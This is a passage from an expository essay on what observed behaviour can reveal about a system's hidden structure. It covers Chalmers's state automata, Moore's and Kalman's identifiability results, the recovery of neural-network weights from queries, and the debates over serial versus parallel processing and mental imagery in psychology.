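Chalmers's solution was to use what he called combinatorial state automata, whose states have several components. A system implements one only if each component corresponds to a distinct physical region and every combination of component states leads to the right next combination.

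In the two-relay counter, each 1 flips the first relay, and the second flips whenever the first goes off. Someone might try to imitate it with two copies of the paper tape in separate boxes, reading the first relay's state from the number of 1s on the first tape and the second relay's state from the number of 1s on the second. The imitation works as long as the tapes match.

If we put a tape with one 1 in the first box and a blank tape in the second, then under the grouping the first relay is on and the second is off. When the next 1 arrives, the first relay should go off and the second should come on. The first tape now has two 1s, which correctly means "off", but the second has one 1, which also means "off". The imitation fails because the second box responds only to the input and its own contents, whereas the second relay responds to the first. Setting an internal part to a chosen value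 and recording what changes is called an intervention. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) rejects Putnam's mappings on similar grounds, because a rock has nothing that responds lawfully to such changes.

This requirement excludes almost every false implementation. Chalmers described an exception, a system in which every component records the input and the previous contents of all the components. It passes the test with recombined parts, but with three components it triples in size at every step. After 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large, and it would soon outgrow the known universe. Chalmers still thought a definition should exclude it and suggested requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but he left the details open.

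The requirement may also exclude too much. Computers with virtual memory move a stored value from place to place, so the value has no fixed region of its own. The counter built from a ring of four relays has a similar problem, because any set of relays large enough to show whether the count is odd overlaps any set large enough to show whether it is in the upper half. On Chalmers's definition, the ring therefore does not implement the two-relay design, even though it goes through the same four states in the same order. That result seems right for a claim about parts but much too strict for a claim about states.

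Without the requirement of separate regions, however, Chalmers showed that any system that implements the single-state version of an automaton would also implement the version with components, because each component could be an arbitrary grouping of the whole system's states. Artificial neural networks face the same difficulty. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that, under minimal conditions, every network implements every algorithm if there are no constraints on the mapping.

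To apply the test, someone has to know where one part ends and another begins. They also have to be able to set the parts separately, or have other evidence of what would happen if they did. A record of inputs and outputs provides neither. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), which identifies a computational state by its causal role rather than by an observer's label, accepts that any scientific account has to choose its variables and boundaries. That choice can affect whether the variables interact. In Ashby's algebraic example, x and y affect each other, but their difference and sum do not.

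Searle expected that a tighter definition of computation could probably stop the wall from counting as running WordStar, but he thought it would not solve the deeper problem. In his view, nothing is a 0 or a 1 until someone treats it as one, whereas people define a carburettor by its physical effects. Chalmers granted that an observer may choose among the many automata that a system implements, but held that it is an objective matter whether the system implements a given one. The philosopher Shagrir argues that the available theories even allow one system to implement several different complex automata at once. For questions about mechanism, Chalmers's answer seems enough. A repairer who says that the second relay flips when the first goes off is describing a physical effect, and the description can be true even if nobody treats either relay as a digit.

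### Isaac's two levels

Isaac thinks that the objections of Newman and Putnam confuse two kinds of claim. He compares isomorphism to an allegory, which has to make sense both as a story and as an account of something else. At the formal level, an isomorphism holds between two mathematical models, and one can prove it exactly. At the theoretical level, someone claims that a representation and its target each have certain elements and relations, that the relations match, and that there is some reason to expect the match, such as a process that produces it. This claim is looser, and whoever makes it may still have to discover some of the elements.

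His main example is David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on vision in the late 1950s. They knew that nerves carry a pattern from a cat's retina to its visual cortex, and they recorded from single cells there, but they did not know which features of a scene made the cells fire. Spots of light and dark had no effect. Then a slide pushed too far into the projector sent a moving line across the cat's view, and a cell fired. It was responding to an edge moving at a particular orientation. Hubel and Wiesel had assumed that a structural match existed, but they still had to find it among features that could affect the cells, and could not define a feature afterwards as "whatever was on the screen when the cell fired".

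According to Isaac, Putnam defined a mathematical model of the rock to fit the automaton and then treated features of the model as features of the rock. Isaac compares this to inventing a new order for the fractions so that they match the whole numbers. The match would be real, but it would not answer a question about the usual order.

Isaac gives a similar reply to Newman's objection. He holds that we can know only structure, but that this claim is not trivial because we have already accepted only some relations as candidates for the match. He traces these relations to our methods, the available mathematics and, in perception, our bodies and evolutionary history. Unlike Lewis, he does not say that they have a special status in nature.

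This explains well why scientists are not troubled by rings of coins, but it may not preserve the claim that we know only structure. Hubel and Wiesel could narrow down the candidates because they knew about the nerves between eye and cortex, and from this they could work out which relation to study and what pattern to expect. If the choice of candidates is only a choice of method, it is no evidence that the hidden things stand in those relations. If it rests instead on knowledge of the system, Isaac's concession is much the same as the one in Newman's repair. The builder of a behavioural model needs such knowledge, and has to get it from outside the record.

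Isaac's distinction also bears on structural realism, a family of views that give structure a special place in science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* credits James Ladyman with distinguishing its epistemic and ontic forms in 1998. The epistemic form resembles Russell's view that we can know only structure. The ontic form holds that structure is more fundamental than the things that have it, or even that no such things exist. Its defenders often argue from physics, where a theory may define electrons entirely by their place in a mathematical structure and give no other way to tell them apart.

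Isaac accepts that a well-confirmed theory gives a realist reason to believe in the structure it describes. But he objects to inferring that a difference does not exist in the world because the equations leave it out. Two quantities can be exactly equal in a model, but a measurement can show only that they agree within some margin. Someone would make a similar mistake by concluding that the modulo-4 counter does not distinguish 0 from 2 because the parity machine does not.

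## What behaviour can and cannot determine

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Moore used thought experiments to work out how much an experimenter can learn about a sealed machine. His machines are of the same type as the odd-or-even counters and have a finite number of states. The experimenter chooses the inputs, using earlier outputs if necessary, and records the machine's outputs. Moore proved limits on what this procedure can establish, as well as results it can establish once the experimenter assumes something about the machine.

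### Why no finite experiment is enough

Moore proved in his Theorem 2 that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would have given the same results, even though a further experiment could tell the two apart. He did this by constructing the other machine.

Suppose an experimenter has given a box 100 inputs, and every reading agrees with the parity machine. A rival machine with 204 states would give the same readings. It consists of 102 copies of the parity machine's two states, with the copies numbered 0 to 101. Each input still switches the state between odd and even or leaves it alone, but it also moves the machine to the next copy. The lamp works normally in copies 0 to 100. In copy 101 it shows "odd" for even and "even" for odd, and the next input leads back to copy 0. If the machine starts in copy 0, its lamp is right for the first 100 inputs and wrong after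 the 101st.

One more input would rule out this rival, but a rival with 103 copies would fit the longer record. Testing several identical boxes at once does not help either, because a rival with more copies than there are steps in the longest test would still fit the results. Moore concluded that no experiment can pick out a completely unknown machine from the class of all machines.

The 204-state machine is an implausible guess about an ordinary device, but the record contains no reason to dismiss it. That reason has to come from what people know about devices or from a general preference for simple guesses.

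### The machine with the fewest states

Even if an experimenter knew the outcome of every possible experiment, many machines would still fit. Moore's Theorem 4 identifies the smallest of them when the machine is strongly connected, meaning that some sequence of inputs leads from any state to any other. Among all the machines that no experiment can distinguish from a given strongly connected machine, exactly one has the fewest states, ignoring what the states are called. Moore called it the reduced form, and it is the reduced machine defined earlier.

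The theorem needs the condition about connections because an experimenter cannot return the machine to a state it has left for good. One cell of Ashby's table stayed empty for the same reason.

A coin machine shows how to find the reduced machine. It sells an item for 15p, takes 5p and 10p coins and gives no change. When the hatch is open, the next coin of either kind drops through and shuts it. The designer happened to use one state for having received two 5p coins and another for having received one 10p coin.

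| Present state | After a 5p coin | After a 10p coin | Hatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing paid | one five | one ten | shut |
| one five | two fives | paid | shut |
| two fives | paid | paid | shut |
| one ten | paid | paid | shut |
| paid | nothing paid | nothing paid | open |

We first group the states by what the hatch shows, which puts "paid" on its own and the other four together. We then split any group whose members lead to different groups after the same coin. A 5p coin opens the hatch from "two fives" and "one ten" but not from the other two, and a 10p coin opens it from "one five" but not from "nothing paid". Only "two fives" and "one ten" remain together. Either coin takes both of these states to "paid", so they can't be split. The reduced machine has four states and keeps track of the total but not the coins that made it up.

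Every strongly connected machine with this behaviour maps onto the reduced machine by a homomorphism, so each must make at least the reduced machine's four distinctions. We therefore know that something inside the box must differ between 5p paid and 10p paid, because the same coin has different effects afterwards. But the behaviour sets only a minimum, and does not show whether the machine also distinguishes two 5p coins from one 10p coin, as this one does.

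The states of a reduced machine can even be defined from its behaviour alone. In *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (1959), Michael Rabin and Dana Scott present a theorem of the mathematician Anil Nerode that does this for machines whose output is yes or no. Two input sequences are equivalent if following each with the same further inputs always produces the same output. Each class of equivalent sequences is a state. In the coin machine, "5p, 5p" and "10p" belong to the same class. A reduced machine is therefore a re-coding of the complete behaviour in Ashby's sense, and an instrumentalist can use it without believing that its states correspond one to one to anything in the box.

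### Identifying a machine when the number of states is limited

Moore's Theorem 9 shows that, under modest assumptions, one finite experiment on a single copy of a machine is enough to identify it. The theorem assumes the experimenter knows that the machine has n states, m possible inputs and p possible outputs, that it is strongly connected, and that all its states can be distinguished from one another.

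If the box has two states, two inputs and a lamp that shows "odd" or "even", the experiment can be very short. The two states must show different outputs, since otherwise nobody could distinguish them, so the lamp reveals the state. If the lamp shows "even" at the start and the inputs 0, 1, 0, 1 produce "even", "odd", "odd", "even", the experimenter has seen every state respond to every input and knows that the box is the parity machine. The 204-state rival would have passed the same test, but the assumption of two states rules it out.

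In general, the experimenter can list every possible pairing of a table that meets the conditions with a state the machine might now be in. They pick two entries that predict different outputs for some sequence of inputs, then apply that sequence, which rules out at least one of them. Because the list is finite, repeating this eventually leaves only entries that predict the same outputs for every future experiment. Under Moore's conditions, those entries all contain the same table.

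The experiment may take a very long time, though. There are at most nⁿᵐpⁿ/n! different tables, because each of the nm cells can contain any of n states, each state can show any of p outputs, and the n! ways of renaming the states make no difference. Moore's upper bound on the experiment's length is n² times this number.

He used a combination lock to show that some machines take very many steps to identify. The lock has ten keys and seven states. Pressing the next correct digit advances it by one state, and pressing a wrong digit returns it to the start. After six correct digits in a row, it reaches the seventh state and opens, and any further key returns it to the start. There are a million possible combinations. Each key press completes at most one new run of six digits, so it can rule out at most one combination, and an experimenter may need about a million steps to be certain of the right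 one. Until the lock opens, the record is the same as that of a box whose keys do nothing.

For machines of this size, Moore's general upper bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁹ steps. The theorem guarantees that a sufficient experiment exists, but nobody could carry it out on anything much larger than a toy example without knowing more about the machine.

An experimenter who has a machine's complete table may still be unable to determine which state the machine started in. Moore gave an example with four states, three of which output 0. The input 0 sends the first and third of these three to the same next state, and the input 1 sends the first and second to the same next state. If the machine starts in the first state, the experimenter can no longer rule out the third after entering 0, or the second after entering 1. An experimenter with a second copy in the same starting state could try both inputs,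 but with only one machine the experimenter cannot identify the starting state. Moore compared this with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

### What the experimenter has identified

An experimenter who completes Moore's experiment has a table of transitions between states. This makes precise Ashby's remark that behaviour identifies a mechanism up to an isomorphism, but the table doesn't determine what parts the machine is made of, as was also the case with Ashby's relay circuits. The coin machine's four-state table could describe two relays or a notched wheel that turns further for a larger coin.

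Rabin and Scott's *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* treats a machine as a black box, deliberately setting aside its construction. A table of the machine's stable states is enough to predict what it will do, however many wires, tubes or relays it contains.

Their work also shows that the smallest number of states needed depends on which kinds of machine are allowed. They imagined a black box with a keyboard. Someone types a question in symbols, presses an "end of question" button, and sees a light for yes or no. Suppose the symbols are 0 and 1, and the light signals yes if the tenth symbol from the end was a 1. A machine that reads each symbol once and keeps no other record has to remember the last ten, because any of them might turn out to be the tenth from the end. That takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, states.

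The box might instead store the symbols on a tape and, when someone presses the button, step back ten places and read the symbol there. About a dozen states, not counting the tape, are enough to control this. Rabin and Scott proved that a finite machine that can move back and forth along its tape can't answer any question that a finite one-way machine can't, so a correct answer is no evidence about which way the box works. Someone who assumes the box is a one-way machine will correctly calculate that such a machine needs 1,024 states, but will be wrong about the box if it uses a tape.

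### Linear systems and changes of coordinates

Engineers met the same problem with systems that change continuously. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, asked what the relation between inputs and outputs reveals about a linear system, one in which all the effects simply add up. Such a system obeys two equations:

dx/dt = Fx + Gu

y = Hx

Here u is the list of inputs, y the list of outputs and x the list of hidden state variables. The matrix F describes how the state variables affect one another, G how the inputs affect the state variables, and H how the state variables combine to give the outputs. If the matrices stay constant and the system starts at rest, its responses to a brief pulse at each input determine its response to any other input signal.

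Now replace the state variables with mixtures of them, x̂ = Tx, where T is any constant matrix that can be inverted. The equations keep the same form with new matrices:

F̂ = TFT⁻¹, Ĝ = TG, Ĥ = HT⁻¹

Changing the state's coordinates from x to x̂ = Tx does not change the output, since Ĥx̂ = HT⁻¹Tx = Hx. Kalman proved that any two constant systems that respond identically and have the fewest possible state variables differ only by such a change of coordinates.

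That freedom can conceal how the parts are connected, as the change of variables did in Ashby's algebraic example. Imagine two water tanks, each with a drain, joined by a pipe. Water enters the first tank at a rate u that the experimenter controls, and a gauge y shows its level. On a suitable scale, the levels x₁ and x₂ change as follows:

dx₁/dt = −2x₁ + x₂ + u

dx₂/dt = x₁ − 2x₂

y = x₁

Let s be the sum of the two levels and d the first minus the second. The same system then becomes:

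ds/dt = −s + u

dd/dt = −3d + u

y = ½(s + d)

These equations also describe two tanks with no pipe between them. Each receives water at rate u, one drains three times as fast as the other, and the gauge shows the average of their levels. If both systems start empty, their gauges will always match, however the tap is adjusted. From the readings, the experimenter can establish that any linear model with the fewest possible variables has two variables and decay rates of 1 and 3, because changing coordinates alters neither. But in the first system these are the decay rates of the sum and difference of the two levels, not of separate tanks, and the experimenter cannot tell from the gauge whether there is a pipe.

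Many systems can fit the same set of responses, and Kalman asked which of them is the actual one. He answered that the responses identify only the part of a system that the inputs can affect and that affects the outputs. He called a system controllable if the inputs can affect every state variable and every combination of them, and observable if all of these affect the outputs. Gilbert (1963) noted that an unobservable system has modes of behaviour that nobody can discover from its outputs.

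One of Kalman's examples is a circuit with two parallel branches, one containing a resistor and a coil, the other a resistor and a capacitor. If the component values are suitably matched and there is no initial current or charge, the total current is always proportional to the applied voltage, so from outside the circuit behaves exactly like a single resistor. The coil and capacitor are both active, but their effects on the total current cancel. If something had disturbed them unequally before the experiment, an extra current would appear and die away, but the experimenter cannot cause that disturbance from the terminals.

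A hidden part can also make a system fail without warning. Kalman described an analog computer, which represents a system's variables as voltages, set up with more components than the behaviour requires. If the surplus part is unstable and has no effect on the output, slight electrical noise in it will grow unnoticed until the computer exceeds its working range and fails.

Kalman compared his result with Moore's Theorem 4 and judged that both concern the same abstract facts. Moore's "strongly connected" corresponds to "controllable", and two indistinguishable states correspond to two states whose difference is unobservable. Kalman took the link further in *Lectures on Controllability and Observability* (1968), where one chapter defines a system's states by Nerode's classes. In *Existence and uniqueness of minimal realizations of nonlinear systems*, Hector Sussmann later showed that the smallest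 model is also unique up to isomorphism for a broad class of smooth nonlinear systems.

Behaviour determines a system less uniquely when we assume less about the class it belongs to. If F, G and H may vary with time, behaviour may not even determine whether the system is stable. Kalman warned that, in this case, one system that fits the responses may settle down after a disturbance while another runs away.

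### Recovering the weights of a network

Artificial neural networks allow a much more detailed result. A simple network has a single layer of hidden units between its input and its output. Each unit multiplies the inputs by numbers called weights, adds a constant, and passes the total through a fixed curve. If the curve is tanh, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1, the whole network computes:

f(x) = c₀ + c₁ tanh(a₁·x + b₁) + … + cₙ tanh(aₙ·x + bₙ)

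Unit j has weights aⱼ, a constant bⱼ and a weight cⱼ in the output. Some changes to these numbers don't affect the output. We can list the units in another order. We can also reverse the signs of aⱼ, bⱼ and cⱼ together, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

In a 1992 paper, Sussmann studied minimal networks, which have the fewest units that can compute their function. He proved that if two minimal networks with a single hidden layer of tanh units compute the same function, they have the same weights, except that the hidden units may be in a different order and some may have the signs of their bias and all their weights reversed. A minimal network with ten hidden units therefore has 2¹⁰ × 10!, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent versions.

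Far more sets of weights can produce the same function when a network is not minimal. For example, two units with identical incoming weights and output weights of 1 and 2 have the same effect as one unit with an output weight of 3. So do two such units with output weights of 0.5 and 2.5, or −7 and 10. The function determines the sum of the output weights but not the individual weights.

Sussmann's result is much stronger than Kalman's because tanh acts on each unit separately. In a linear system, we can replace two state variables with their sum and difference, then adjust the rest of the system so that its behaviour stays the same. We cannot do this with two hidden units, because the tanh of a sum is not a weighted sum of the separate tanhs. Without the tanh, the formula would reduce to a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs, and we could learn almost nothing about the hidden units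 from the function.

Later work extended the result to other networks:

- Albertini and Sontag (1993), in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, proved a similar theorem for networks with feedback, on the assumption that all the units share one nonlinear curve and that the weights avoid certain special values.
- Charles Fefferman and Scott Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*, dealt with tanh networks that have many layers. Their conditions exclude, for example, any two units in a layer whose constants have the same size. If two networks both meet the conditions and have the same output for every input, they are isomorphic.
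- *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) considers deep networks whose curves are polynomials. It finds that the function fixes the weights up to the order of the units if the network does not reduce to a smaller one, though the general result depends on an unproved conjecture.

Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, summarised the earlier literature as showing that the function a network computes determines the network up to certain symmetries, provided that the network meets "genericity conditions", which exclude special coincidences among the weights. Because the weights are hidden, an experimenter has to assume these conditions before drawing any conclusion from the outputs.

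The activation function also affects which differences between networks remain hidden. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. As *Normal Alignment* (2026) explains, we can multiply the weights into a ReLU unit by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the network's output. At best, then, we can use queries to recover the weights up to this rescaling and the order of the units.

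The uniqueness theorems assume that the experimenter knows the function perfectly, but real experimenters can make only a finite number of queries. Since about 2020, researchers have developed methods for recovering weights in practice. One method trains several deliberately oversized "student" networks to imitate the original, groups similar units across the students, merges each group into one unit and adjusts the result. The method is expected to work because a student that matches the original on every possible input must contain copies of the original's units, up to symmetries. This guarantee does not cover a student that matches the original only on the queries, for the reason Moore gave in Theorem 2. *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries* (2025) tries to improve the method by choosing more informative queries.

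*Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) describes a procedure that works through a particular class of polynomial networks one layer at a time. The procedure first finds the space of mixtures that contains a layer's weights. This doesn't determine the individual units, much as Kalman's change of coordinates doesn't determine the individual tanks. The procedure then uses the known form of the network to separate the units.

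Recording the hidden layers as well removes the remaining ambiguity, but the system is then no longer a black box. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) proves that, for a suitable curve and all but exceptional weights and inputs, a finite number of inputs then fixes every weight exactly, including the order and signs of the units. One more input than the number of units in the widest layer before the output is enough, counting the input layer. A network with 784 input units and narrower hidden layers would need 785 inputs. This works because each input gives one linear equation for a unit's weights and constant, provided the experimenter knows what enters and leaves the unit and can reverse the curve.

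### Where the assumptions come from

Behaviour reveals a system's structure, as Albertini and Sontag's title could suggest, but only to someone who already knows what class of system it is and that it has no surplus parts. Behaviour alone cannot establish either assumption.

Sussmann's theorem compares networks only within the class of tanh networks, so the uniqueness of the weights is no evidence that a system is a tanh network. Suppose that a box computes e²ˣ, subtracts 1, and divides the result by e²ˣ + 1. The answer is exactly tanh(x). By the theorem, the minimal tanh network for this box is unique apart from a change of signs. It has a single unit with an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1, but the box contains no such unit and performs only an exponentiation, a subtraction, an addition and a division.

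An experimenter may still have excellent evidence about the class a system belongs to. If a program's makers have described it as a ReLU network, someone querying it does not have to consider exponentials or relays. Ashby would have called this borrowed knowledge, and it can justify inferring the hidden weights. But the inference depends on the description being accurate, and more queries will not reveal an error that leaves the outputs unchanged.

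The assumption of minimality is harder to support in this way, because designers have many reasons to add parts that ordinary behaviour does not reveal. An engineer may include a spare relay in case the first fails, or a separate counter for 10p coins to help whoever empties the machine. The reduced machine leaves both out. It may be the best model for predicting the hatch, but Moore's theorem does not show that it is the machine in the box. Whether its simplicity is a reason to believe in it is a separate question.

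## Rival models of the mind that predict the same data

Moore's experimenter could identify a sealed machine after assuming a limit on its number of states. Psychologists have no such limit for the mind, but they can measure how long a person takes to respond. Since the 1960s they have used these times to work out which steps the mind goes through, but rival models predict the same times.

### Searching a short list

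In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, Sternberg (1966) reported an experiment in which people saw a list of one to six digits, one at a time. Two seconds after the last digit, they received a warning signal and then saw a test digit. They pulled one lever if the test digit had been in the list and another if it had not. They made very few mistakes, but their average response time rose in an almost perfectly straight line as the list grew, by about 38 milliseconds (ms) for each extra digit, from a base of 397 ms.

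Sternberg inferred that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time, taking about 38 ms for each comparison. The base time covers the steps that do not depend on the length of the list, such as seeing the test digit and moving the lever.

Sternberg also inferred that the search continues after it finds a match. If it stopped, people who had seen a list of s digits would make s comparisons to reject a digit but only (s + 1)/2 on average to accept one, so response times for "yes" would increase with list length half as fast as those for "no". For lists of two to six digits, the two increased at almost the same rate. Sternberg admitted that continuing after a match seems wasteful, but suggested that checking for a match might be so slow that doing it after every comparison would take longer than searching the whole list.

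A process that works on one item at a time is serial, and one that works on several at once is parallel. Sternberg considered whether people might compare the test digit with the whole list in parallel. If all the comparisons started and finished together, the length of the list would not affect the response time. If their durations varied independently and the response had to wait for the slowest, longer lists would take longer, because they would be more likely to include a slow comparison. But the response times in Sternberg's data rose more steeply than this effect could produce.

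### How serial and parallel processes imitate each other

Sternberg's limit assumes that each comparison runs as fast in a long list as in a short one. Townsend (1990) explains in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* that the limit therefore doesn't exclude parallel processes with limited capacity, which slow down when there are more items to compare. Townsend and others had shown in the years after Sternberg's experiment that large classes of serial and parallel models predict the same response times.

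Suppose a parallel process works on two items at once, finishing each at an average rate of 10 per second. Suppose also that an item's chance of finishing in the next millisecond does not depend on how long the process has already spent on it. Each item then takes 100 ms on average. While both are unfinished, the combined rate is 20 per second, so the first completion comes after 50 ms on average. The time already spent on the remaining item does not shorten the time it still needs, so it takes another 100 ms on average.

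Suppose a serial process picks one of the two items at random, works on it at a rate of 20 per second, and then works on the other at 10 per second. On average, its first completion also comes after 50 ms and its second 100 ms later. The full distributions of both times match as well, and each item is equally likely to finish first. Even an experimenter who could record when each item was finished could not tell the two processes apart.

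This serial process is rather strange, because it works faster on its first item when another is waiting. With three items, its rates would have to be 30, 20 and 10 per second. The parallel process that imitates Sternberg's serial search is much more natural. It has a fixed total capacity of about 26 comparisons per second, shared equally among the unfinished digits. With six digits, each gets a rate of about 4.4 per second, and whenever one is finished the others speed up. On average, one comparison finishes every 38 ms, however many digits remain, so the average time for a list rises linearly with its length.

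Townsend pointed out that a parallel machine made of wires, gears or neurons still works differently from a serial one. Only their mathematical descriptions coincide, and only for what a particular experiment records. He concluded that a rising line shows a limit on capacity, whatever its cause, while a flat line can be strong evidence for parallel processing. Many psychologists had continued to read rising lines as proof of serial processing, and he warned that an unchallenged convention soon becomes accepted as fact. Thornton and Gilden, in *Parallel and Serial Processes in Visual Search*, likewise found that a large body of research on how people search a scene was mostly inconclusive, because the usual methods could not distinguish parallel from serial processing.

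### Images and propositions

A similar problem arose in the debate over mental imagery. When people imagine an object, they may use something like a picture, which represents the object as an array of points, or they may use propositions, which are abstract statements about the object's parts and their arrangement. Anderson (1978) argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that behaviour alone cannot settle which they use. An experiment can only test a representation together with the processes that use it, so a theorist can assume a different representation and still predict the same behaviour by choosing different processes.

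His argument divides a model into three processes. E encodes a stimulus S as an internal state, T transforms one internal state into another, and D turns an internal state into a response. Let f be a function that translates every state of this model into a state of a second model, which uses another kind of representation. The second model's processes can then be:

E\*(S) = f(E(S))

T\* = f T f⁻¹

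D\* = D f⁻¹

T\* translates a state of the second model into the first model's representation, transforms it as the first model would, and translates the result back. The second model therefore goes through translated versions of the first model's states in the same order and gives the same responses. Kalman's change of coordinates for linear systems has the same form.

Anderson's argument has three conditions. The translation must be one-to-one, so that it keeps every distinction the first model makes. It must be computable in both directions. Each step of the second model must also take as long as the corresponding step of the first, even though the recipe replaces one operation with three. Anderson allowed the second model to run its operations faster where necessary, since nobody knew enough about the brain to rule this out.

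He illustrated the argument with experiments in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. In the imagery model, the letter is a grid of 1s and 0s. The model rotates the grid in small steps until the letter is upright, then compares it with a stored grid. In the propositional model, the letter is a list of lines, with their lengths and their angles to the letter's axis. If it followed the recipe literally, this model would turn the list into a grid, rotate the grid and turn it back into a list. But it can get the same result by changing the letter's orientation in the list. If each step is 10 degrees, both models need nine steps for a letter tilted by 90 degrees. Finding that people take longer over more tilted letters therefore gives an experimenter no reason to prefer either model.

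The two models have isomorphic sequences of states, and Anderson sympathised with people who felt that this made the distinction between the models almost meaningless. In both models the letter's orientation changes gradually, so their equivalence gives no reason to doubt that it does. The experiment leaves open whether the orientation belongs to a grid or a list.

Anderson thought that only decisive physiological evidence could show whether a mental image is pictorial or propositional. He preferred to build one model that explained the known results, without trying to distinguish it from every rival. An experiment could still prove such a model wrong, along with every other model that makes the same predictions.

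### Whether the imitation is good enough

In *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1978), Hayes-Roth replied that Anderson's theorem did not support his conclusions. He rejected the assumption that an invertible function relates the states of rival theories. He also denied that a propositional model deserves as much credit as an image model merely because it can account for the same data.

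The statement "the cup is to the left of the plate" illustrates the first objection. It leaves out the distance between them, but a picture has to show one. Many pictures fit the statement, so nobody can translate it back into the original picture. Anderson could satisfy his condition by adding statements about distance until the list contained everything in the picture. But he would then be giving up the original theory, which might have predicted that people remember the cup's side and forget its distance.

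Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, thought that Anderson had ignored how psychologists choose between theories. Suppose two theories predict the same response times, but one calculates them from a separate equation, while the other derives them from the number of operations the mind performs. Psychologists would prefer the second. This is a good objection to a model whose author adjusts its speed to fit the data, as Anderson's general recipe may require. It is weaker against the two models of letter rotation, since both explain the response times by the number of small turns.

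Pylyshyn called two theories weakly equivalent if they specify different mechanisms that produce the same behaviour. Strong equivalence requires them to produce that behaviour through the same steps. To establish strong equivalence, psychologists have to know which operations are basic to the mind, because a single step in one model may be a long calculation in another. Pylyshyn called these basic operations, together with the way the mind stores and retrieves information, its functional or cognitive architecture.

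He proposed response times as one kind of evidence. Two calculators might always give the same answers but use different methods. One multiplies by repeated addition, so it needs 12 additions for 7 × 12 and 900 for 7 × 900. The other works through the digits, as children learn to do at school, and takes about the same time for both. If times count as outputs, the calculators are not behaviourally equivalent. But an observer who infers the first calculator's method from its times has to assume that the additions all take about the same time and don't overlap. In Sternberg's experiment, the dispute is about whether the comparisons overlap.

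*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that behavioural evidence such as response times cannot decide between models unless the models' states correlate with brain states. That requirement seems too strict if a psychologist already has good evidence about the mind's basic operations, but response times alone do not provide that evidence.

### Whether beliefs and goals change the result

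Pylyshyn also asked whether a pattern of behaviour changes when people's beliefs or goals do. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, he imagines an unknown box that sends out electrical pulses. A double pulse usually comes before a single one, but the order reverses after a certain longer signal. An engineer could build a model that reproduces this pattern and learn almost nothing about the box. The box transmits English words in Morse code, in which two short pulses stand for *i*, one for *e*, and the longer signal for *c*. The pattern is the spelling rule "*i* before *e* except after *c*". If the box transmitted German, the pattern would disappear without any change to the wiring.

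He applied this test to a well-known experiment by the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn. People memorised a map, imagined it, and focused on one place, such as a church. The experimenter then named a second place, and the participants pressed a button when they could "see" it. They took longer when the second place was further from the first, and most researchers concluded that mental images have something like distances in them.

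Pylyshyn and his colleagues gave people a real map with lights on it, where turning on one light turned off the others. They then asked people to imagine one light going out and another coming on elsewhere. This time, the distance between the lights did not affect how quickly people responded. Pylyshyn took this as evidence that the original pattern came from what people know about looking across a map, not from their cognitive architecture.

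The result counts against the view that people have to scan an image to get from one place to another. It is weaker evidence against picture-like images, since someone watching a real map can also notice a new light without looking at everything in between. The test also does not help settle whether Sternberg's search is serial or parallel, because either would still be possible if people's beliefs had no effect on the 38 ms.

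### Experiments that separate serial from parallel

A more promising approach is to slow down the processing of each item separately. Suppose a person has to deal with two items, A and B, and the experimenter can make either of them dim. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that a bright item always takes 100 ms and a dim one 150 ms. The average times in milliseconds would be:

| Process | Both bright | One dim | Both dim |
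|---|---|---|---|
| Serial, finishes both | 200 | 250 | 300 |
| Serial in random order, stops after one | 100 | 125 | 150 |
| Parallel, waits for both | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Parallel, responds to the first finished | 100 | 100 | 150 |

In a serial process, dimming the second item adds as much time as dimming the first. In a parallel process that waits for both items, the second dimming adds no time, because the person was already waiting for a slow item. In a parallel process that responds as soon as either item finishes, the first dimming adds no time, because the bright item still finishes on time. Real processing times vary, so the differences are less sharp, but Townsend reports proofs that they keep the same direction in all parallel processes whose parts work independently.

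In 1995, Townsend and Nozawa extended the method from averages to whole distributions. At each moment, they took the proportion of responses still to come when both items were dim, subtracted the proportion when only A was dim and the proportion when only B was dim, then added the proportion when both were bright. The result stays at zero for a serial process that stops after one item. For a serial process that finishes both, it is first negative and then positive by an equal amount. Averages cannot distinguish these two processes because the negative and positive parts cancel.

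All these tests assume selective influence, meaning that dimming A affects only the time spent on A. A parallel process that shares a fixed capacity can break this assumption. Suppose each bright item needs 100 ms of the full capacity and each dim one 150 ms, and that any capacity freed by a finished item goes to the other. The process then takes 200 ms for two bright items, 250 ms if one is dim and 300 ms if both are, just like the serial process that finishes both. But dimming A also delays B if B is dim, because B then finishes at 300 ms instead of 250 ms.

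An experimenter could tell these two processes apart by interrupting them. After 100 ms with two bright items, the serial process has finished one and not begun the other, while the parallel process has half finished both. Townsend and a colleague used this difference in a method where people give a second response to each item, since someone who has partly processed an item should do better than chance on a second guess. Their pilot data fitted the loosest version of the serial hypothesis but were hard to reconcile with stricter versions. The method cannot exclude a process that switches between unfinished items, which would also leave several items partly done.

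Townsend therefore recommended combining several methods, and expected the answers to hold only for particular tasks. In one series of experiments, people seemed to match complex patterns serially but could perhaps match simple ones in parallel. Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, still called serial and parallel models "shockingly hard to tell apart". They wrote that psychologists must also consider when the process stops, whether its parts affect one another, and how its capacity changes with the load. According to Emory University's *Scanning Short-Term Memory*, Sternberg reviewed the alternative explanations of the original memory experiment in 2016 and still found a serial search of the whole list the best one.

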